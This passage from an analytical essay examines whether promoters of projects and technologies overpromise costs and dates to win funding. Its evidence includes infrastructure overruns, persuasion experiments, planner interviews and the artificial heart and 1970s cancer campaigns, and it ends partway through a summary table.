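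Seeking approval sometimes raises a project's estimated cost. Promoters first proposed the Stad Ship Tunnel in 1985 for fishing vessels, and later enlarged the design to take big passenger ships. The estimated cost rose almost tenfold, but the larger tunnel was easier to argue for, and the national government was to pay. Technology advocates may likewise gain more from promising a more ambitious machine than a cheap or early one.

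The Rogfast road tunnel shows how hard it is to tell a low estimate from a changed project. Its estimated cost, adjusted for inflation, rose from 3.4 billion kroner in 2002 to 16.8 billion in 2017. Over those years, planners added a second tube, increased the lanes from two to four and made the tunnel 20 percent longer. Whether the first estimate was an overpromise depends on whether planners in 2002 already expected the smaller tunnel to be inadequate. Welde thinks many of the original assumptions were probably unrealistic from the start.

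Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the general point. They note that the real decision often comes long before the formal one and that overruns measured from that earlier date are substantially higher, so they consider their own figures too low. An early decision also means that the approved budget may not be the promise that won the funding. DeBakey gave his date for the artificial heart before anyone had designed the device in detail, so it resembles a Norwegian first estimate more than an approved budget.

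Norway requires outside reviewers to check cost estimates before parliament decides, and Welde wants such checks to come earlier. The Norwegian pattern therefore fits the idea that promoters give low figures until somebody checks them. The same pattern would appear if first estimates were honest but projects with low ones were more likely to go ahead. Telling the two explanations apart would require early estimates for ideas that were dropped, and then careful costing of those ideas, which nobody has reason to pay for.

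### New plants, crowdfunding and share sales

In 1981 Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers, at the American research organization RAND, studied pioneer process plants, the first chemical or energy plants to use a new process on a commercial scale. Companies tended to underestimate these plants' costs and overestimate their output. Three features explained most of the variation in the cost errors: how much of the technology was new, how complex the plant was, and how complete the design was at the time of the estimate.

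Errors that follow such visible features are partly predictable, so someone with records from many companies could have corrected for them. A single company had built few such plants, so its engineers may never have seen the pattern. The RAND comparison cannot show whether the errors were deliberate, because unfamiliar technology makes it easier both to overlook problems and to leave them out on purpose. It also deals mainly with cost and output. Still, it suggests that forecasts will be worse for a device nobody has built than for a road, whatever the forecaster's motive.

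Crowdfunding bears more directly on the question because founders on websites such as Kickstarter tell the public when they expect to deliver a product while asking them to pay for it in advance. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, reported in 2014 that most of the funded design and technology projects he followed on Kickstarter delivered late. Few founders appeared to be frauds. Delays tended to be longer for projects that raised more money and for those that raised far more than they had asked for.

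Unexpected demand explains the link between money and delay more simply than the idea that founders with the most to gain gave the least realistic dates. A founder who planned to make 500 watches by hand and receives orders for 10,000 needs a factory, and the original date may have been reasonable for 500. Unfunded projects usually deliver nothing, so nobody can check whether their dates were just as early. Evidence of the founders' intentions would be what they knew when they set the date, for example a quotation from a supplier who needed longer than the campaign allowed.

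Share sales make it possible to compare what a company says at ordinary times with what it says as its need for money approaches. In a study published in 2000, the accounting researchers Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm examined what companies disclosed before issuing new shares. In the months before the sale, these companies disclosed much more than usual, especially where managers had the most discretion, and their share prices rose. When the sale was announced, prices fell much further for companies that had sharply increased disclosure than for those that had kept it steady, possibly because investors decided the extra disclosure had been hype.

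This design is better than a list of overruns because it compares companies with their own earlier behavior. Lang and Lundholm found that companies disclosed more before selling shares to raise money, but did not make forward-looking statements more often. American securities law discourages such statements at that time. The timing alone does not prove that managers meant to mislead, since they may choose to sell shares when they have good news to report.

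The need for money can also produce forecasts that are too low. In 2004 Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki studied analysts' forecasts of company profits. The forecasts tended to start too high and then fall, often to a level the company could beat when it reported. The shift to beatable forecasts was strongest where the company or its managers sold shares after the report. The researchers infer that managers had led analysts to lower their forecasts because shares sell better after a pleasant surprise.

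A technology advocate usually receives money soon after making a promise and long before the result is known. These managers sold after investors had compared the forecast with the result, which happened within months. If the researchers are right, the same wish for money made the managers cautious, because a missed forecast would have lowered the price. General optimism would not explain why forecasts became too low just before a sale.

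The study still does not show whether managers deliberately kept forecasts low. Its forecasts came from analysts, who may have lowered them unprompted to stay on good terms with the companies. Managers may also have decided to sell shares only after good results had raised the price, in which case the coming sale did not cause the low forecast. Records of what managers told analysts, compared with the companies' internal profit forecasts from the same weeks, would show whether managers led analysts to expect less profit than the managers themselves expected.

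## Experiments and interviews on what promoters believe

Project records show how far a promise missed, but not whether the person who made it knew it was unrealistic. To study what promoters believe, some researchers have paid people to persuade others and then measured the persuaders' private beliefs. Others have asked planners, academics and engineers how they arrived at their figures. The experiments suggest that people can come to believe their own overpromises, while the interviews show that at least some forecasters knowingly change their numbers.

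### Paying people to persuade

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave an intelligence test to 288 people recruited at random from the volunteer pool of a Munich laboratory. After the test, they told half of the participants, but not the rest, that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Every participant then privately estimated the probability of having scored in the top two of their group of four. There was a €3 prize for accuracy, and the instructions stressed that no other participant would see the estimates.

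Half the people in each group of four are in its top two, so the answers should average 50 percent. People who did not know about the €15 averaged 57.8 percent, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 percent. The prospect of pay thus raised average overconfidence from 7.8 points to 12.0. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant if one very modest participant in the uninformed group is excluded. However, a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 percent against 54.4 percent (p = 0.006).

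On these figures, the prospect of pay accounts for about 35 percent of the persuaders' overconfidence in the first experiment and 59 percent in the second, and the rest would have been there without it.

The extra confidence also helped persuaders convince others. The uninformed group became "employers" who met the persuaders and judged how likely each was to be in the top two. Before these meetings, a computer had given each persuader a hint about their result that was right three times out of four. Among persuaders who had performed equally well, those who happened to get good news received ratings 5.7 points higher (p = 0.02). Actually being in the top two made no clear difference to the ratings.

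Among persuaders who claimed the same percentage, those who privately believed it more strongly got higher ratings, apparently because employers picked up something in their manner. If people cannot fully fake confidence, an advocate who believes the pitch has an advantage over one who is pretending, and has it without having decided to deceive anyone.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

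Debates are closer than test scores to public claims about technology. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organizers assigned the sides at random, so the debaters' earlier opinions could not explain which side they argued. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, they estimated how likely certain statements were to be true, and were again paid for accuracy. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good.

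Debaters thought facts were more likely to be true when they favored their own side. The two sides' estimates differed by 7.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also differed by 5.9 points on the chance that supporters of the motion would win most of the other debates on it. In a test where debaters divided money between charities, the side they argued had little effect on their choices.

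Each side moved by only about half of the 7.2-point gap between them. In the online competitions, adjudicators who had no side to argue answered the same questions, and their average fell between those of the two teams. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects they found were about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies. They suspect the difference arises because journals prefer to publish large effects and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed.

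The bias was small but hard to remove. Raising the accuracy prize from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on factual beliefs. After debaters had heard the other side for an hour, the factual gap narrowed only to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence grew to about 8. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about facts but just as much confidence in their side. Adjudicators, many of them former debaters, correctly predicted the bias. These results weaken Flyvbjerg's argument that a profession would have unlearned sincere optimism if it had wanted to, though the average debater had only a little over two years' experience.

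The likely mechanism is preparation. Debaters spent their 15 minutes thinking mostly of arguments for their own side, and then seem to have judged the question by those arguments without allowing for how they had collected them. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) similarly found that when people could look for information about their own test performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in a way that was likely to bring them good news. The overall effect on their beliefs was small, about 0.11 standard deviations by Schwardmann and colleagues' calculation. Someone who writes funding proposals for years does much the same as the debaters, because the work consists of collecting reasons why the project will succeed.

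### Rewards for finishing early

Unlike these experiments, a survey of Canadian taxpayers by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Heather MacDonald, published in 1997, asked people to predict a date. People who expected a refund had a reason to file early, and they predicted earlier dates than people who expected none. The refund affected their predictions more than their actual filing dates. On average, taxpayers mailed their forms about a week later than they had predicted, although they remembered their past record correctly. People owed a refund may differ from other taxpayers in other ways, so the survey alone cannot show that the money caused the optimism.

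Random assignment deals with that problem, but the results are less clear. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995), a master's thesis, describes two experiments in which people solved two timed sets of anagrams and predicted how long a third would take. Some could win money for finishing quickly, some for predicting accurately, some for both and some for neither. In the second experiment, the reward for speed led people to predict shorter times, but they also finished faster, so some of their optimism was justified.

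In the first experiment, people offered a reward for accuracy were more over-optimistic than the others, mainly because they took longer over the anagrams. The second experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants' written accounts of their reasoning were more consistent with a motivated bias. Those offered a reward for accuracy more often averaged their earlier times, while those offered a reward for speed more often dismissed theirs and expected to improve.

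These rewards were for finishing early, whereas a promoter gets money for promising to finish early and may get it even if the work is late. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid for the promise but were not asked for a date. Researchers could run a closer test by asking people to estimate how long a task will take, telling half of them that a funder will pay the team with the most attractive schedule, and then asking everyone for a second private estimate before timing the work.

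### Why sincerity is not accuracy

Suppose the evidence supports a date 12 years away. An advocate privately expects 9 years and tells the funder 7. The overpromise of 5 years then has two parts:

(evidence − private belief) + (private belief − promise) = (12 − 9) + (9 − 7) = 3 + 2

Suppose an advocate promises a technology in 7 years but privately expects it to take 9, and it actually takes 12. A leaked internal schedule would reveal only the 2-year gap between the promise and the private estimate. If the need for money had led the advocate to believe the 7-year estimate, the schedule would reveal no gap, though the promise would still be 5 years too early.

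An advocate who has invested their savings in a project or turned down a better job for it probably believes the date they promise. People often treat such sacrifices as a reason to trust the forecast, but they are evidence only that the advocate is sincere. The debaters stayed biased even when an accurate answer was worth ten times as much, so a willingness to bet on a date is poor evidence that the need to persuade hasn't biased the estimate.

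When someone formed an estimate matters more than whether they sincerely believe it. Schwardmann and colleagues review a 1995 experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues asked 94 people to negotiate over a fictitious lawsuit. Some learned which side they would take before they read the case papers, and others learned afterwards. Opponents who knew their sides in advance were about $26,000 further apart on a fair settlement. A later replication found an effect about half as large. An estimate that a scientist wrote down before having a project to fund should therefore be more useful than the same scientist's sincere estimate today.

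The experiments found that self-persuasion shifted beliefs by a few percentage points, after minutes of preparation and with small sums at stake. They do not show that it can turn an estimate of 12 years into 7. A career spent raising money might produce much larger shifts, but it also brings setbacks that could correct them, and no experiment lasted long enough to test this. A real advocate's optimism may also have come before any need for funds, as with Quiggin's hopeful settlers.

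### What forecasters admit

Interviews can reveal when promoters know that their figures are wrong. The most detailed accounts come from Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, planners and consultants involved in American transit projects. Flyvbjerg recounts several of them in his 2005 paper. In one, a young planner estimated that a light-rail extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to redo the work and get twelve to fifteen thousand, because he thought a federal grant required that many. When she refused, he asked her boss to give the job to someone else.

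Another planner admitted having repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line cost more and carried fewer people than promised, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff and that they seemed to have made a big mistake.

In these cases at least one person knew that the forecast was false, and the reason for changing it was money. It can still be hard to say whether "the promoter" knew, because a forecast passes through several people. The planner who changed the figures knew what was wrong with them, but a later spokesperson who had never seen the original estimate could present them to a funder sincerely.

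The British evidence is less direct. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI published interviews with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large transport projects. The planner who spoke of knowingly low budgets was among them, but most of the other remarks Flyvbjerg quotes describe selective emphasis. One interviewee compared getting approval to passing a test, and said this led people to focus on showing the project at its best. A project manager said most decent consultants would reject obviously bad projects, but many had an incentive to keep doubtful ones going. The consultants replied that their clients had asked them to concentrate on benefits.

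People can overpromise by choosing what to emphasize, even if every number they give is true. The debaters seem to have persuaded themselves in the same way. Many of these people may have been unable to say when emphasis became misrepresentation.

Some promoters apparently believe in their projects but not in their forecasts. In an opinion piece for ENR, an American construction magazine, Flyvbjerg writes that most promoters think their projects will benefit society and feel that this justifies doctoring the forecasts. An advocate can therefore sincerely say that a machine will change the world while knowing that it won't be ready in five years.

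Researchers describe similar pressure in grant applications. In 2017 Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer published interviews with about fifty academics at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia. Funders in both countries had asked applicants to describe the future benefits of their research. Many of the academics said that applicants exaggerated these benefits, and some admitted doing so themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec has described similar exaggeration in proposals for AI research. Two universities cannot represent a whole profession, and the claims concerned benefits more than dates. However, the applicants had a direct financial reason to exaggerate.

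NASA's Inspector General interviewed 85 people for a 2012 report on why the agency's projects miss their cost and schedule goals. The auditors chose people for their experience, including current and former NASA leaders and project managers. Many described a culture of optimism that helps engineers attempt very difficult things but also leads them to underestimate cost and time. Some spoke of a "Hubble psychology", after the space telescope that launched late and far over budget and then became a triumph. Managers with this attitude expect NASA to find more money for a project in trouble and people to forget the overrun once it succeeds.

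A manager who expects a late project to be rescued may sincerely believe its schedule but have little reason to check it, because a delay would do the project little harm. The NASA interviews therefore support the claim that advocates expect a small penalty for missing their dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether those advocates knew the dates were too early.

### How much testimony proves

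In *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg (2007) claims that the British and American interviews "falsify" the idea that honest error or optimism bias causes low cost estimates where political pressure is high. In *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, Osland and Strand (2010) object that some planners' admissions cannot show that misrepresentation is the main cause. They also accuse Flyvbjerg of a "hermeneutics of suspicion", a habit of looking for hidden self-interest in whatever people do. On this approach, a planner who admits lying confirms the theory, while one who denies it could be lying to the researcher too.

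They are right that denials are evidence too. If 30 percent of interviewees would admit to misrepresentation when it is widespread, and 5 percent when it is rare, each admission multiplies the odds that it is widespread by 6. Each interview without an admission multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so roughly six of these cancel one admission. Two admissions in five interviews would favor widespread misrepresentation by about 14 to 1, while two in twenty would count against it by about 7 to 1.

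Readers need to know how many people were interviewed and how researchers chose them, but Flyvbjerg's 2005 account gives neither for Wachs's study or for the British one. A few vivid stories cannot establish what Wachs calls "nearly universal abuse", though he may be correct. Planners may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a politician forced them to change a forecast than to admit that they got it wrong.

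Interviews are also badly suited to comparing deception with optimism bias. Flyvbjerg notes that forecasters rarely name optimism as a main cause of their errors, but concedes that they may be unaware of it. Someone who changed a forecast on a superior's orders can remember doing so, while someone who slowly came to find an early date reasonable while preparing has no comparable event to report. Interviews may also miss much deliberate deception, because people have legal and professional reasons to hide it.

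Osland and Strand offer counterexamples from Norway. In one evaluation of eight road projects, five cost less than estimated and seven produced larger benefits than forecast. These results count against the claim that misrepresentation is universal. But eight projects is a small sample, and if the estimates date from formal approval, they would miss the large increases that Welde and colleagues found before that stage.

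Their stronger evidence comes from studies of road funding in Norway, which found that the ratio of benefits to costs had little influence on which projects politicians chose. The politicians cared more about local interests and a fair division of money between regions. In Kristiansand, planners recommended a cheap road, the city council wanted a more expensive one that was better for the city's environment, and the national government backed the council. A planner gains little by doctoring a forecast that the funder will ignore. This limits Flyvbjerg's theory but doesn't contradict the funding account, which predicts early dates only where funders pay attention to them.

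Osland and Strand also point out that Flyvbjerg has no data on rejected projects, so he cannot show what his phrase "survival of the unfittest" implies, that the most misrepresented projects win. That objection does not apply to the accounts of Wachs's two planners, who described what someone had asked them to change and why.

The interviews are good evidence that forecasters sometimes knowingly overpromise to win money, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens. A better survey would choose forecasters at random and protect them from the consequences of answering truthfully. Each could privately toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads, and on tails say truthfully whether they had ever changed a forecast to win funding. If 65 out of 100 said yes, about 50 of them would have said it because they tossed heads. The other 15 would come from the roughly 50 people who tossed tails,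 so the researcher could estimate that about 30 percent of forecasters had changed a forecast, without knowing which ones.

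## Medical research: the artificial heart and the war on cancer

The planners and engineers in those interviews described their own conduct from memory, but the original documents survive for two American medical campaigns, so we can check who gave a date, to whom, and how much money was at stake. Advocates of the artificial heart expected it by about 1970, and advocates of more cancer research talked of conquering the disease by 1976. Both groups cited the space program as proof that enough money could solve a hard technical problem on schedule.

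### A heart by 1970

In 1963 prominent researchers told Congress that an artificial heart would be possible if they had more money, particularly for bioengineering. The Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart* gives no target date in its summary of their testimony. That year, at DeBakey's suggestion, the advisory council of the National Heart Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main medical research agency, recommended a long-range program to build a permanent heart. Congress approved $581,000 for the program in 1964, after much lobbying by DeBakey, according to the historian McKellar (2013) in *Negotiating Risk*.

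The government took much of its advice from people who hoped to do the work. The institute's 1964 advisory group included leading researchers in the field, who urged the institute to move faster. A presidential commission chaired by DeBakey also recommended developing an artificial heart. People who had chosen to work on artificial hearts probably thought them feasible, so their advice would have leaned towards optimism even if it was honest.

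In 1965 Congress asked NIH how much extra money it would need to start planning for an artificial heart, and NIH requested $40 million for fiscal years 1965 to 1968. That May, DeBakey offered a heart within three to five years for $50 million. He told Time that surgeons had already solved most of their part of the problem, leaving materials and power supply to physicists and industry. Artificial hearts had by then worked for 40 hours or more, and DeBakey asked whether it was presumptuous to expect 40 days or even 40 years, which is almost 9,000 times as long as 40 hours.

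NIH's own schedule was no more cautious. The National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* describes a master plan in which competing companies would design and test components by the end of 1967, and the winner would build prototypes by the autumn of 1969. By 1970 NIH would have complete specifications for mass-producing, installing and maintaining artificial hearts.

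James Shannon, the director of NIH, supported the program in public but doubted its main goal. In 1966 he wrote to the Surgeon General and to the cabinet secretary above him that total replacement of the heart was not yet feasible, and that concentrating on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease. A year later, according to the Institute of Medicine, he persuaded Congress that NIH could develop the heart for less than the $10 million a year it was then receiving. He also changed the program's name to include heart attacks and used some of its money for other heart research. Shannon may have changed his mind about the heart by then, but the lower estimate would also have helped him justify spending the money elsewhere.

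Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, addressed both Congress and the public about the artificial heart. Lederberg (1965) told Representative John Fogarty in a March letter that an official of the National Heart Institute had telephoned to ask him for a statement. The institute had therefore recruited a favorable witness, though Lederberg added that he had earlier urged the same program on his own initiative. In the statement, *Engineering Development of the Mechanical Heart-Pump* (1965), he told the appropriations committees that he saw no fundamental reason why engineers could not design a useful pump at once. He thought the necessary materials, energy supply, control and reliability were all within reach of existing technology. He expected the device to be closer in complexity to a guided missile than to a lunar mission, but he gave no date.

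Lederberg wrote in a Washington Post column, *The 'Heart Gap' Will Cause Soul-Ache* (July 1966), that machinery to save at least 100,000 American lives a year would probably be ready by 1970. If the need for money had produced this date, he would be expected to give it to the appropriations committees and be more careful in the newspaper. The column also did little to promote the heart. It took the heart's success for granted and warned that machines would be scarce for several years. Lederberg thought that a worse stage, in which many patients stayed alive but could not leave their machines for long, might well last ten years or more, and he put its cost at around $100 billion.

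### Why the heart was late

By 1967 Congress was providing $10 million a year, close to the slower version of DeBakey's offer, which was $50 million spread over five years. The money came about two years late and Shannon diverted part of it, so DeBakey's defenders can say that he never received the funding on which his date depended. But even five years after 1967, when the surgeon Clarence Dennis took over the program in March 1972, nobody had yet made a reliable long-term heart.

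The main technical obstacles were the ones DeBakey had named in 1965, which the National Library of Medicine lists as the need for materials that blood would tolerate and a power source that could be implanted. In 1969 a task force set up by the Heart Institute called materials the most serious problem and judged that an implantable power source was years away.

DeBakey and Lederberg had misjudged how much basic science was missing. Dennis concluded that the program had borrowed systems engineering, a management method that works well when the underlying science is already known. NIH, however, had started with seriously inadequate knowledge of physiology, blood and plastics. Its contractors kept their results to themselves because they were competing, and a staff of six to eight people oversaw more than 100 contracts. The staff renewed expensive contracts after token reviews while ending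 cheaper studies of essential physiology.

The early target date probably delayed the artificial heart. Hiring companies to build components would have been sensible for a heart five years away, but if it was decades away, the money should have gone first to research on blood and materials. Dennis called NIH's contracts "an extravagant and unproductive way" to pay for that research.

The search for a power source shows how much the program relied on interested parties to judge what was feasible. In 1967 the Heart Institute and the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid four companies to design an engine powered by heat from decaying radioactive material. All four told the agencies that this was the only possible energy source for a fully implantable heart, and that enough patients needed one to justify a large research effort. McKellar quotes Commission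 official William Mott as saying that his staff were always looking for new problems "to match with our solutions".

In 1973 a panel drawn mostly from outside biomedical research strongly advised against using nuclear power for the artificial heart, and the Commission stopped funding it. The Heart Institute had asked the panel only about legal, social, ethical and similar questions, so neither the advice nor the end of funding shows that the companies were wrong about the engineering.

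### The rescue of 1988

In 1982 the surgeon William DeVries implanted an artificial heart called the Jarvik-7 in a dying patient, Barney Clark, who lived for another 112 days. DeVries implanted the same model in three more patients. The Jarvik-7 ran on compressed air from a machine outside the body, and the government was still trying to develop a fully implantable heart. Around the start of 1988, it awarded four research groups contracts worth $5.6 million each.

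That May, Claude Lenfant, the director of what was by then the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, announced that he would stop funding the complete artificial heart. He said that a pump to assist the left side of the heart would be ready for patients much sooner, and that he could not afford to test it while also developing a complete heart. Reports of complications in Jarvik-7 patients also influenced him. Lenfant preferred the device that looked closer to ready, as funders do according to the funding account.

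The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbying Blitz Seen Behind Restoring of Funds for Artificial Heart Research* describes how the contractors lobbied to restore their funding. They hired a Boston law firm familiar with Washington and called senators and representatives from every affected state. They also attended a meeting of the institute's scientific advisory council, which passed a resolution calling their research "technically feasible, clinically important and timely". O. H. Frazier, a council member, belonged to one of the four groups.

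Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah, where one of the groups worked, then summoned Lenfant to his office. Senate staff found that the institute's budget was about to rise by $75 million. They drafted amendments that would have forced every NIH institute to honor existing contracts before awarding new grants. Lenfant called Hatch's office and offered to restore the money if the senators dropped the amendments.

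The contractors apparently won without promising a new date. They had signed contracts, support in several states and an endorsement from the advisory council. This fits the idea that lateness does a program little harm, but also suggests that promising an early date matters most before the first large appropriation, when a program has no contractors to defend it.

As of 2026, surgeons use total artificial hearts mainly to keep patients alive until a donor heart arrives. Nobody makes the mass-produced permanent replacement that NIH planned to have ready by 1970. If NIH adopted its plan in 1966, the slip ratio is at least 15. DeBakey's estimate was closer for the lesser goal he offered, "the vital parts" of a heart. In 1990 the institute paid for a trial of 20 implantable assist pumps. If those pumps count as vital parts, they took 25 years instead of three to five, a slip ratio of between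 5 and 8.

### Cancer by the bicentennial

The campaign to cure cancer by 1976 began when its leaders were worried about money. Mary Lasker, a wealthy philanthropist, had lobbied for cancer research since the 1940s. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* reports that the budget of the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, grew from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961. Optimism was common in those years. Kenneth Endicott, the first director of the institute's drug-testing program, predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow". But by the late 1960s, funding had stalled and Lasker's main allies in Congress were gone. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, lists the decline in research money among Lasker's reasons for seeking a new initiative.

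On December 9, 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which Lasker had founded, ran a full-page advertisement titled *Mr. Nixon* in the Washington Post and the New York Times. Her lobbyist Luke Quinn wrote the text. The committee asked President Richard Nixon to remember the 318,000 Americans who had died of cancer the year before "as you agonize over the Budget". It quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that doctors were very close to a cure and lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. The committee mentioned a date only in a question, asking why the country did not try to conquer cancer by its 200th birthday, so nobody could later accuse the committee of breaking a promise.

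An undated memo from about the same time, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, called for making the conquest of cancer "a National Goal by 1976". It compared the roughly $200 million spent each year on cancer research with about $5 billion for space. It also conceded that cancer was a group of diseases, that drugs worked against only four or five minor forms, and that they brought only temporary remissions against the biggest killers. Those facts gave little reason to expect a general cure within seven years.

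Congress soon adopted the date. In March 1970, at Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney, one of the most feared budget cutters in Washington, introduced a resolution that made the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". The resolution tied the date to funding by calling on Congress to appropriate the necessary money, but it didn't specify a sum. Both houses unanimously passed a slightly amended version that summer. Neither politicians nor scientists objected, and Rettig remarks that everyone could benefit from the resolution while nobody had to take responsibility for it.

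Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas introduced a second resolution, setting up a panel to recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. Years earlier, experts had assured him that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade, and he was looking for a way to spend that much. His resolution allowed only six years, and the funding their estimate depended on was not yet available.

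Lasker and her allies chose most of the panel. Rettig writes that they picked enough like-minded veterans of earlier campaigns to guarantee the outcome, along with prominent Republican businessmen who could head off opposition from the White House. In December 1970 the panel reported that recent scientific advances justified a national program, although nobody fully understood the nature of cancer. It wanted a new agency outside NIH, and Time put the cost of its proposals at $6 billion over ten years, a schedule that ran well past 1976.

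### What Nixon promised

Later accounts often attribute the 1976 date to Nixon. Kolata writes in *Advances Elusive in the Long Drive to Cure Cancer* that Nixon announced a new goal in 1971 of curing cancer by the bicentennial. Nixon's main statements from the time do not support this. In the cancer passage of his January 1971 State of the Union address, reprinted in *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he asked for an extra $100 million to find a cure but gave no date.

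In May 1971, Nixon warned of "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration" (*Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, 1971). When he signed the National Cancer Act that December, he wrote that nobody could predict the rate of progress with confidence (*Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*). At the ceremony, Nixon (1971) said he did not want to raise false hopes. The following September, he told an audience of cancer doctors that no one could "even predict how fast this program is going to go" (*Remarks to a National Cancer Conference in Los Angeles, California*, 1972).

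The 1976 date almost certainly came from Lasker's campaign and from Congress. Nixon may have named it on some other occasion, but that would have contradicted what he said before, during and after the Act's passage. He did not have to sign Rooney's resolution, because a concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of Congress and does not go to the president.

He asked for $100 million without giving a date and got it, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the funding explanation. But by then he hardly needed a date. Time reported that both parties were convinced money could cure cancer and were competing for the credit. Lasker's allies had used the date a year earlier, when they were still trying to get politicians interested.

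### Money, dissent and disappointment

The National Cancer Act made $1.59 billion available over three years, or about $530 million a year. That was a record but only about half of Yarborough's billion, and inflation absorbed much of the increase in the 1970s. Defenders of the billion-dollar promise can therefore say that Congress never provided the money it depended on. This defense is weaker for Rooney's resolution, which left Congress to decide how much was necessary.

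Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, thought that money could not yet produce a cure. He told Time in 1971 that trying to cure cancer then might be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of motion. He was challenging the campaign's favorite argument, the analogy with the moon landing. Engineers had understood the physics of spaceflight long before they built a moon rocket, but biologists did not understand how most cancers worked.

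Spiegelman's objection seems to go against his own interest, because a bigger cancer budget might have helped his institute. But many academic scientists opposed the campaign because they feared that a separate cancer agency would take money and talent from basic research. Shannon, who had retired from NIH, complained of "rapacious empire builders". Spiegelman may have shared this worry, so his view may not have been fully disinterested. The memo had proposed him for its commission, but he was not among the 26 members of Yarborough's panel.

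Public doubts began before the bicentennial. In February 1971 a doctor told ABC News that the field had never been so "ready to pop", but a CBS broadcast in May 1975 was more skeptical, according to Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories. In January 1975 Frank Rauscher, the director of the National Cancer Institute, published a progress report in which he wrote of reducing cases and deaths on the way to an "ultimate conquest" of the disease. In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, which reprints the report, the oncologist Otis Brawley notes that officials often issued such reports to keep up public support. This one, he notes, counted earlier detection and longer survival after diagnosis as signs of progress, but both can improve without any fall in deaths.

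Rauscher praised a screening program that would examine more than 270,000 women for breast cancer. Two years later a pathologist reviewed 506 of the smallest growths it had found and decided that 66 were not cancer, even at its earliest stage. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually by removal of the breast and surrounding tissue. Brawley calls this an example of putting science into practice too fast. He does not blame the 1976 date, and doctors might have rushed into screening anyway.

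The National Library of Medicine concludes that Lasker weakened her own political influence and added to public skepticism about medical research by suggesting that doctors could conquer cancer within a few years. The program survived, however, and Congress had already renewed it in 1974.

### Cancer goals after 1976

In January 1984, The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000* reported that the National Cancer Institute's next major goal was to halve the projected death rate from cancer by 2000. According to a report excerpted in The Cancer Letter, this assumed "full, aggressive application of existing knowledge", so the goal depended on doctors and the public changing what they did, with no stated budget. *The Next Fifteen Years*, published by ACCC, an association of cancer centers, shows how ambitious the assumption was. Full use of current treatments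 might cut deaths by 10 to 15 percent, and expected advances by another 10 percent. Prevention and screening would have to supply the rest, at least half of the planned reduction.

The cancer death rate did not peak until 1991. Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* reports that the age-adjusted rate then fell by less than 1 percent a year through the 1990s. By 2000 it was therefore less than 9 percent below its peak. The institute missed its target by a large margin, though the exact shortfall depends on the rate it had projected.

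In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then head of the institute, announced that he wanted to eliminate cancer deaths and suffering by 2015 (*Cancer Research and 90 Billion Metaphor*, 2020). This went much further than halving deaths and allowed only twelve years. An official who asks for a budget every year always has some interest in making success look near, whether or not he says how much money it would take to meet a particular date.

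The American Cancer Society, a charity, had its own, more modest goal for 2015. According to The ASCO Post, the society's board challenged the country in 1996 to halve the cancer death rate from its 1990 level. The society later reported a fall of roughly 25 percent, half of what it had sought. The country missed von Eschenbach's goal by a much wider margin. Deaths fell most for cancers that doctors could already prevent, detect early or treat, such as lung, colon and breast cancer.

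In February 2022 President Joe Biden announced a goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. Meeting it would require an average fall of about 2.7 percent a year, more than twice the average of about 1.1 percent between 1990 and 2015. Nobody can fully judge whether the goal has been met until 2047.

### The three tests

The table lists what the main speakers stood to gain and the dates they gave.

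| Speaker | Audience | Possible gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBakey, 1965 | Magazine readers | A large program in his own field | Three to five years, for $50 million |
| Lederberg, 1965 | Appropriations committees | Nothing obvious | None |
| Lederberg, 1966 | Newspaper readers | Nothing obvious | 1970 |
| Shannon, 1966 | His superiors | Money for other research | Not yet feasible |
| Yarborough, 1970 | The Senate | A billion dollars a year for cancer research | 1976 |
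| Nixon, 1971 | Congress and the public | $100 million and political credit | None |
| Spiegelman, 1971 | Magazine readers | Perhaps a larger budget, perhaps less for basic research | Not yet feasible |

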